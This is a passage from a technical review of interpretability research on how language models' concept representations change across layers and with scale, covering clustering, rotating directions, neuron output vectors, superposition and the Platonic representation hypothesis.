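$$\rho=\frac{k}{N\,V}$$

where $N$ is the number of activations and $V$ is the volume of a ball that reaches the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$. Two peaks count as separate clusters only if the density between them drops by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the method merges them. Unlike many clustering methods, this one doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

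In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a maximum around layer 16, then fell sharply over three layers. The maximum was 14 for plain questions, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, there were 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of the network and 10 to 20 in the second. The drop in clusters depends partly on the drop in dimension, because the method uses the estimated dimension to compute $V$. A lower estimate shrinks the contrast between a peak and its surroundings, so fewer peaks pass the test. Llama-2-7B had no clear maximum in dimension, but its clusters changed in the same two phases.

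The clusters in early layers corresponded to exam subjects. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, with five examples in the prompt, 75 of 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their questions from one subject. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects, which is 0 for a chance grouping and 1 for a perfect match, reached 0.82. Without examples, it stayed below 0.27. Repeated text may account for some of the gap. The pool contained only five examples per subject, so if the examples matched the question's subject, as is usual with MMLU, all questions on a subject followed the same five examples. The score without examples is therefore a safer measure of how strongly the questions alone cluster by subject.

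In the second half of the network, clusters corresponded better to the letter of the answer, most clearly in the fine-tuned models. Image classifiers similarly gather each category into a tighter cloud in their later layers. When a language model has to produce one of four letters, separating them by the final layers should help it do so.

Clusters can shift from subjects to letters while each subject keeps its direction. Suppose each subject adds its own vector of length 1 to the activation, each letter adds its own vector of length 3 in a later layer, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. Before the letter vectors are added, questions on the same subject coincide. Afterwards, two questions on the same subject with different answers are 4.2 apart, while two questions on different subjects with the same answer are 1.4 apart. The questions now cluster by letter, but a probe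 for the subject works as well as before.

### Directions that turn

Better evidence that concepts change direction is that tools built to read the last layer work less well on middle layers. The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and uses it to score the vocabulary as though it were the final activation. In Oskin's 12-layer models, the final prediction ranked first and stayed there only from layer 9.2 on average, and for 39% of tokens only at the last layer. The tuned lens, a later tool, recovers more information from the middle layers by learning a separate translation for each. Researchers usually train separate probes and sparse autoencoders for each layer too.

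A need for translation doesn't show what has changed, so Oskin measured the motion of a set of concept directions from one layer to the next. He first found the rotation $R$ that best carries about 250,000 ordinary activations, collected in the rows of a table $X$, onto those of the same tokens one layer later, $Y$:

$$\min_R\ \|XR-Y\|\qquad\text{with}\qquad R^\top R=I$$

He then applied this rotation to the concept directions, which had played no part in the fit. It predicted their new arrangement with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that nothing had moved. The average turn was about 29 degrees per layer. These numbers fit together: if every direction turned by exactly 29 degrees and nothing else changed, the assumption of no movement would score

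$$1-2(1-\cos 29^\circ)\approx0.75$$

So in these models, the concepts mostly kept their arrangement relative to each other while the whole arrangement rotated. Three rotations of 29 degrees in the same plane would leave a direction 87 degrees from where it started. If each rotation turned the direction into a new dimension, the total would be about 48 degrees.

The particular direction also seems to have little effect on performance. Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between the two halves of a model before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. The evidence is limited because the models are small and only five of the nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model. Oskin left the other four out of the averages.

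Sofroniew and colleagues studied 171 emotion concepts in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the activations for stories about it and subtracted the average over all emotions. The arrangement of the emotions was similarly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones, according to *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026). The arrangement's main axes were how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The whole arrangement may still rotate from layer to layer, as it does in Oskin's models.

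### Concepts that emerge at different depths

Henry studied the layers at which a concept becomes easy to separate from its opposite. For seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and causation, he compared contrasting sets of texts in 35 models from eight families. At each layer he took the difference between the two sets' average activations and measured how far apart the sets were. The separation often peaked at several layers, which suggests that a model can process a concept in more than one stretch of layers. In related work, Henry found that the direction separating the two sets keeps turning within such a stretch and settles after it.

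The number of peaks is the weakest part of this evidence. Henry's detector treats the layers around every peak as a "concept allocation zone", even if the peak is not statistically significant, so random variation between layers can add zones. The second version of the paper, from August 2026, corrects and retracts claims from the first. Before the analysis, Henry predicted that removing a concept would work best in the middle of a zone, but the results did not support this. In some models the layer made no difference to how well removal worked, as one would expect if the same information were available at many depths.

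The depth at which a concept appears can also depend on the token examined. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built steering vectors for 512 concepts, such as moods and fears, in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that all ended with the same few formatting tokens. Vectors from the marker that opens the assistant's header worked for about 75% of the fears, while those from the marker that closes it worked for about 10%. For moods, vectors from the closing marker worked 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the opening marker.

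Picking, at each layer, the token that attended most to the words expressing the concept raised the average success rate to 78%, from 49% with the closing marker used in earlier work. A concept that seems to be missing from a layer may therefore be present there at another token position. A fair comparison of layers would have to search several token positions at each layer, with the same effort for every concept.

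### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, make the strongest case for stability. Their work, published on 23 November as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at what individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. For an input $x$, a neuron contributes

$$\Delta h=a(x)\,w$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the input, and $w$ is a fixed vector. Most earlier research labelled neurons by the inputs that make $a(x)$ large. Shone and Dunlap labelled them by $w$.

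One neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name, so it misses this effect on the output.

Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the J-lens takes the slopes that relate small changes at that layer to the model's later processing and averages them over many token positions. The result is a linear map from an activation to the words it favours. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off and moving neuron outputs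 to other layers.

The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have more than one meaning across texts, because its activation can be positive or negative. It can add $w$ in one text and $-w$ in another, and the two may favour different words.

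Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced what drives each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and how later components use its output. They found that most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than their others, though some had several.

The stability comes partly from the additive residual stream, which keeps both neuron outputs and steering vectors available to later layers. The less obvious finding is that the layers in between don't change the vector's meaning. The J-lens readings support this, but the lens is imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the lens's average, and that a version which largely discards them recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The tests that move outputs between layers are therefore important,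 because they change the model's computation directly.

### Fixed vectors in a changing mixture

Neurons in different layers can respond to different inputs but write nearly the same vector. An early neuron might add the vector for "John" after the letters "Joh", and a later one might add nearly the same vector after a question about the Gospels. If we compared the two layers only by the inputs that activate their neurons, the representation of "John" would seem to have changed completely.

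Addition can also look like rotation. Let two concepts have the perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ at one layer, both of length 1. Suppose the next layer leaves these vectors in place and adds a little of the other direction to each:

$$u\ \to\ u+0.55\,v,\qquad v\ \to\ v-0.55\,u$$

Both concepts have turned by 29 degrees and are still at right angles to each other, so the arrangement has the same shape. The original $u$ is still there in full, so a probe along $u$ still reads 1 for a text that expresses the first concept. The probe fails because the second concept has acquired a component along $u$, so a text that expresses it now reads −0.55 instead of 0.

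This is close to Oskin's own explanation of the turning. He approximates what a layer adds to the activation $h$ as $Ah$, so the next activation is $(I+A)h$. The layer only stretches the arrangement if $A$ is symmetric, and otherwise also turns it. The matrices in his models were almost as far from symmetric as random ones.

The example reconciles the two findings for neighbouring layers, but not for distant ones. After a turn of 29 degrees, $u$ still has a cosine of 0.87 with the first concept's new direction, so adding $u$ would still mostly express that concept. If the turning continued in the same plane, the cosine would be close to zero two layers later, and a neuron output moved that far should mean something else. But Shone and Dunlap found that meaning stayed roughly constant across most of a 32-layer model. Perhaps concepts turn less per layer in a deeper network, where each layer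 does less of the computation. The averages for a concept may also turn because later layers add related information, while the vectors for individual words stay fixed. Measuring both the turn per layer and the effect of moving neuron outputs in the same model could distinguish these explanations.

A probe can fail at a new layer even when the concept's direction hasn't changed, because activations grow longer with depth, by a factor of about 1.6 between layers 1 and 6 in Oskin's models, and their average shifts. Either change can put the probe's threshold in the wrong place. A quick test is to keep the probe's direction and refit only its scale and constant on activations from the new layer. If accuracy recovers, the old direction still carries the concept. If not, training a new probe at that layer will show whether the concept is still linearly readable there.

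## How a concept's geometry changes as networks grow

We can compare how a small and a large network arrange their concepts, even though their activations have different numbers of dimensions and directions in one have no given counterparts in the other. Suppose two language models of different sizes both place the days of the week on a circle. The large model may have concepts that the small one lacks, such as individual public holidays. Tuesday may lie next to Monday and Wednesday in both models, although the distance from Friday to Saturday differs. Later layers may also respond differently to an activation between two days. The set of concepts, their neighbours, the distances between them and their effect on later layers can each change with size while the others stay the same, so large models may converge in some of these respects but not in others.

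### Coarse concepts that split

The clearest example of concepts changing with network size comes from image networks. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes retraining an improved version of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the neurons were broadly interpretable at every size. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in larger versions several neurons each respond to a more specific kind.

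As networks grow, they may represent broad categories before narrow ones because broad categories account for more of the variation. In the earlier example of "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the contrast between plants and animals was larger than that between flowers and trees. A linear network with a single dimension would therefore make the smallest error by keeping only the broad contrast, which would put "flower" and "tree" at the same point. With three dimensions, it could keep all four words apart.

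Cammarata also argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition in neurons. On the usual account, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated concepts on the same one. The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, and he now explains them differently:

- One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common.
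- A car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. He now says that no later neuron reads it, and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.
- Almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Architectural improvements that researchers had developed for other reasons made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data.

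The last point is the strongest, because it shows that a shortage of neurons didn't force this network to mix unrelated concepts.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzling neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last cases can look unrelated even though each step makes sense.

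In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted positive and negative activations of a neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The audits are preliminary, and the result depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once offers some independent support. But critics remain unconvinced, and the same news report quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

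### Which neurons recur in other models

If larger networks split concepts in similar ways, independently trained ones should have matching neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for matches in language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they ran about 10 million tokens through both and kept the neurons that were each other's best match. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give only about four times as many matches. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters followed a similar rule, but untrained networks did not.

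The matching neurons were also more specialised in larger Pythia models, where more of their strongest activations came from code and mathematics. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so differences in training data are unlikely to be the cause. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from code in several languages almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98).

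To explain the slow growth, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has a limited budget for giving features (their term for concepts) clean neurons. Let the $r$-th most important feature have importance $w_r\propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron captures it. With $N$ neurons, the best allocation solves

$$\max_{s_r\ge0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

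where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that each further improvement to an already clean neuron is worth less. At the optimum, a little more budget must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant among them. This gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The $s_r$ sum to about $r_0^\beta/(\beta-1)$. This sum must equal the budget, so the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. As the network grows, important features therefore get cleaner neurons, but the number of features with clean neurons grows more slowly than the network. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.7.

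Cammarata disputes the theory's assumption that the remaining features share neurons. The best evidence for this assumption comes from the vision models. At each size, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single theme. As size increased, the share of neurons with a single theme rose among matching neurons but fell among the others. In language models, they measured whether a neuron's output favours a few particular words. The average for non-matching neurons stayed near zero, but this is weaker evidence because a neuron in the middle of a network can have a single clear function without favouring particular words.

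### How many neurons a token needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous forum post, reports a different test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test switches off the weakest neurons at each token until the model's loss (its prediction error) has risen by 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues saw when they kept only the strongest 8% or so of the selectable neurons in their model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the *number* rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

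Extra layers account for part of this rise, since the largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers and the smallest has 18, but the number per layer still rose about sixfold. The total also rose in the other three model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

Splitting alone wouldn't cause such a rise. If a neuron for sports cars replaces a general car neuron, the model still needs only one of them for a sentence about a sports car. The larger models must be representing more about each token, spreading each concept over more neurons, or both. The claim that each neuron has one main function could still be true, because a model can need 286,000 neurons even if every one is easy to understand.

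### Superposition and the benefit of width

Even if every neuron has a single meaning, the residual stream can still hold concepts in superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Fewer than 1% of their output vectors could all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap is unavoidable. The overlaps need not be arbitrary, since neurons with related meanings may write similar vectors.

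Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that such overlaps help to explain why larger models predict text better. They adapted the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. It compresses $n$ features into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the width, and then tries to recover them:

$$h=W^\top x,\qquad y=\max(Wh+b,\,0)$$

The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $y$, and each row of $W$ is the vector for one feature. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features and drops the rest. Its loss depends on how often the dropped features occur, so how much widening the network helps depends on the data.

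With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between features. If the first axis points along one feature's direction, the cosine between that direction and another unit vector is the vector's first coordinate. In a network of width $m$, the squares of the vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, so for random vectors the average squared cosine is $1/m$. Doubling the width therefore halves the average squared interference. In the toy model, the loss fell in proportion to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

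Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models of roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the models' losses with

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{\alpha}}+L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that doesn't depend on size, such as the real uncertainty about which word comes next. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the rest.

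The exponent is close to the predicted value of 1, but this doesn't establish why the loss falls. Random vectors also have overlaps of $1/m$, so the overlaps in the output vectors are weak evidence. The wider models usually had more layers, which could also have reduced the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the measurements cover the final output matrix and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies separately and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

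The $1/m$ rule also fails if a network is too narrow. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at once. At small widths, some features received vectors of normal length and others almost none, even though the data gave no reason to prefer one feature to another. Above a critical width, every feature received a vector of about the same length. This width grows roughly as

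$$m^*\sim E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of active features. For their network, $50\ln 200$ is about 265, which has to be multiplied by a constant of moderate size. When some features are more common than others, the common ones tend to receive vectors first, and the critical width is larger.

In this toy model, a small network lacks rare concepts, whereas in Cammarata's image networks a broader concept covers them. The difference may come from the data. Features in the toy model are independent, so no broad category can stand in for a missing feature. Real concepts are related, so a network without a spaniel concept can still represent a spaniel as a dog. One could test this by training networks of several widths on data with known nested categories and checking whether the narrow ones lose the rare subcategories or merge them into broader ones.

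### Convergence on a shared arrangement

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The two networks would then place the same pairs of things close together because they have learned about the same world.

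Researchers test this with captioned images. They record a vision model's activation for each image and a language model's activation for each caption, then compare the two arrangements. One score asks whether each item has the same neighbours in both models:

$$\text{mKNN}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\big|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\big|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^X(i)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the vision model, and $N_k^Y(i)$ contains those in the language model. If an image and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, that item scores 0.3. CKA, the score that Hong and colleagues used to train numbers onto a helix, compares the models' complete tables of inner products instead. Both scores rose as the language models became more capable, which seemed to support the hypothesis.

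But part of that rise comes from size alone, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrated. Width inflates CKA because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly all at right angles to each other. Two unrelated models can then have almost the same table of inner products, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For pure noise spread evenly over $d$ dimensions in both models, the expected score for $n$ items is about

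$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 captioned images, noise would score about 0.16 in 192 dimensions and 0.89 in 8,192. The widths in the comparison span roughly this range. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller for them. The neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its expected value by chance is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

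Depth inflates both scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. They do this because they don't know in advance which layers correspond. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768. The highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

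### Calibration against shuffled captions

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how high the score would be if the images and captions had nothing to do with each other:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, which leaves each model's own geometry intact.
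3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 200.
5. Put the real score and all the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
6. Rescale the real score $T$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

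Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.28 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both calibrated scores are 0.2, so the apparent convergence disappears. Taking the highest score after *each* shuffle is important because calibrating every pair of layers separately and then choosing the best would restore the advantage of deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with language models as large as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. It also reduced the correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Models of video and text showed a similar contrast, although the neighbour score improved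 clearly only with the larger video models.

Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which capable models converge on which items are neighbours. They don't think the distances between neighbours converge too, because a version of CKA that gives most weight to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

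These experiments compare how models arrange whole images and captions, so they give only indirect evidence about the shape of any one concept. Two models could both place a photograph of a cathedral near one of a church and still arrange the weekdays differently.

### Links without lengths

The neighbour score differs from CKA in two ways, so comparing their results doesn't show which difference matters. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole set and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences with a score that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

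For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same tree as points at 0, 1 and 10. The tree links the first point to the second and the second to the third, although the last link has length 2 in one case and 9 in the other.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs of models and much the same calibration. Like the neighbour score, agreement between the trees generally rose with capability. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

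The tree reflects local as well as global structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to anything else. At most two items can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the agreement between the trees is therefore agreement on nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two models agree about its length:

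$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log D_X-\log D_Y\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lengths of the link in the two models, corrected for overall scale. A smaller τ means a stricter test of agreement; this τ is not the calibration threshold. The table shows how much of each score remained.

| Strictness | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
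|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

These figures are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by 15–20% on average. That is fairly close, though distances between neighbours tend to vary little in high-dimensional spaces anyway. The drop in score isn't surprising, because any mismatch lowers the score under a stricter standard. The score's rise with capability also flattened, which is more informative. More capable models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not much more alike in how far apart they place them.

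### Agreement between language models

Language models may agree with each other more closely than they agree with vision models. Hu and colleagues placed about 300 words in the same sentence templates and compared how 23 language models, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, arranged them. Most pairs of models had a CKA, corrected for chance, above 0.7 at similar relative depths. So the collapse of global agreement between vision and language models doesn't rule it out between language models. Scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement. The models also agreed more with each other than with word2vec and GloVe, so word co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the agreement.

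The models also shared some of the ways context shifts a word's representation. For example, to predict how a sentence about feelings shifts "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues found the words whose shifts most resembled that of "dog" in Qwen2.5-7B. They then averaged those words' shifts in Llama, giving more weight to closer matches. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, which were close to chance. The method also worked for a Ministral and a Gemma model.

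Agreement on these shifts was more strongly correlated with capability than with size. Hu and colleagues compared other models with Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable in their set. The CKA between the shifts had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on the MMLU exam and 0.31 with the number of parameters, and the second correlation wasn't statistically significant. Five of the 16 models in this comparison were also from the Qwen2.5 family, so similar training may explain part of the relationship. The researchers also note that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data.

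### Simpler responses to small pushes

Two models could place every concept in the same way and still process the activations differently. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested how well a small linear model predicts the effect of steering. They held the activations of all earlier tokens fixed and considered small changes δ to the last one. A layer then transforms the change approximately as

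$$\delta_{\ell+1}\approx A_\ell\,(\delta_\ell+u_\ell v_\ell)$$

where $v_\ell$ is a concept's direction at layer $\ell$, $u_\ell$ is the strength of the push, and $A_\ell$ contains the layer's slopes. The slopes depend on the prompt, so each prompt has its own linear model.

Nettasinghe and Joseph reduced the equation to 32 dimensions, consisting of the concept's direction and 31 others that mostly capture where a push leads. The reduced model predicts how much a push at each layer changes the concept's final reading. They compared these predictions with the effects of real pushes for toxicity, irony, hate speech, sentiment and similar concepts. The correlation across layers averaged 0.68 in GPT-2, 0.74 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.997 in GPT-2 Large, although the improvement was not steady on every dataset.

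The linear model also helped with steering. Using its predictions to spread a push over the layers of GPT-2 Large often took two to five times less energy (the sum of the squared strengths) than pushing equally at every layer.

It isn't surprising that a linear model works, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough distance. It is more interesting that 32 dimensions are enough, since the activations in GPT-2 Large have 1,280. But three models from one family are weak evidence of a general trend, and the largest has only 774 million parameters. A correlation is also unaffected by errors that multiply every prediction by the same factor.

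### Smooth steps and sharp boundaries

Janiak and colleagues found sharper boundaries between stable regions in larger models. This seems to conflict with a better linear fit, because a linear function has no such boundaries, but the experiments concern changes of very different sizes. Janiak and colleagues moved all the way from one text's activation to another's, while Nettasinghe and Joseph used pushes with a strength of 0.1. If the concept's direction has length 1 and the activation has length 50, a push of 0.1 at right angles to the activation turns it by about 0.1 degrees. In GPT-2 small, plateaus extended to about 40 degrees.

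A function can be nearly linear over short distances and still have a sharp boundary. For example, tanh(20*x*) is four times as steep at zero as tanh(5*x*). But if we start at *x* = 0.5 and move by 0.001, a straight-line prediction of the change is wrong by only 0.5% for tanh(5*x*) and 2% for tanh(20*x*). We couldn't detect the steep rise around zero from either prediction.

The findings don't contradict each other, since both hold in GPT-2 Large. Shinkle and Heimersheim found plateaus with sharp edges in this network, which is also the one that the 32-dimensional linear model describes best. We still don't know whether the range over which the linear model works grows or shrinks with network size. One could test this by strengthening the push in networks of different sizes from one family until the linear prediction fails, then comparing that distance with the distance to the nearest boundary.

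### What is known about frontier models

None of these studies measures a trend up to the largest models in use. The comparisons of neighbours and distances stop at 65 billion parameters, and the test of linear dynamics stops below one billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a counting curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a stable arrangement of emotions, so structured geometry occurs in commercial models. But each result comes from a single model whose developer hasn't published its size, so neither can show the effect of scale.

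Cammarata reports similar findings about neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to the essay's companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues. According to inneratom-ai, that paper's sparsity measurements all come from one model with 35 billion parameters.

Results from smaller models may also not carry over to larger ones, because larger models often differ in more than width. Liu and colleagues expect the number of layers to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where models seem to grow mainly in depth. Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. An expert's neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons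 looked almost as selective. A fair comparison of neurons in small and large models would therefore need to test both on the same mixture of tokens.
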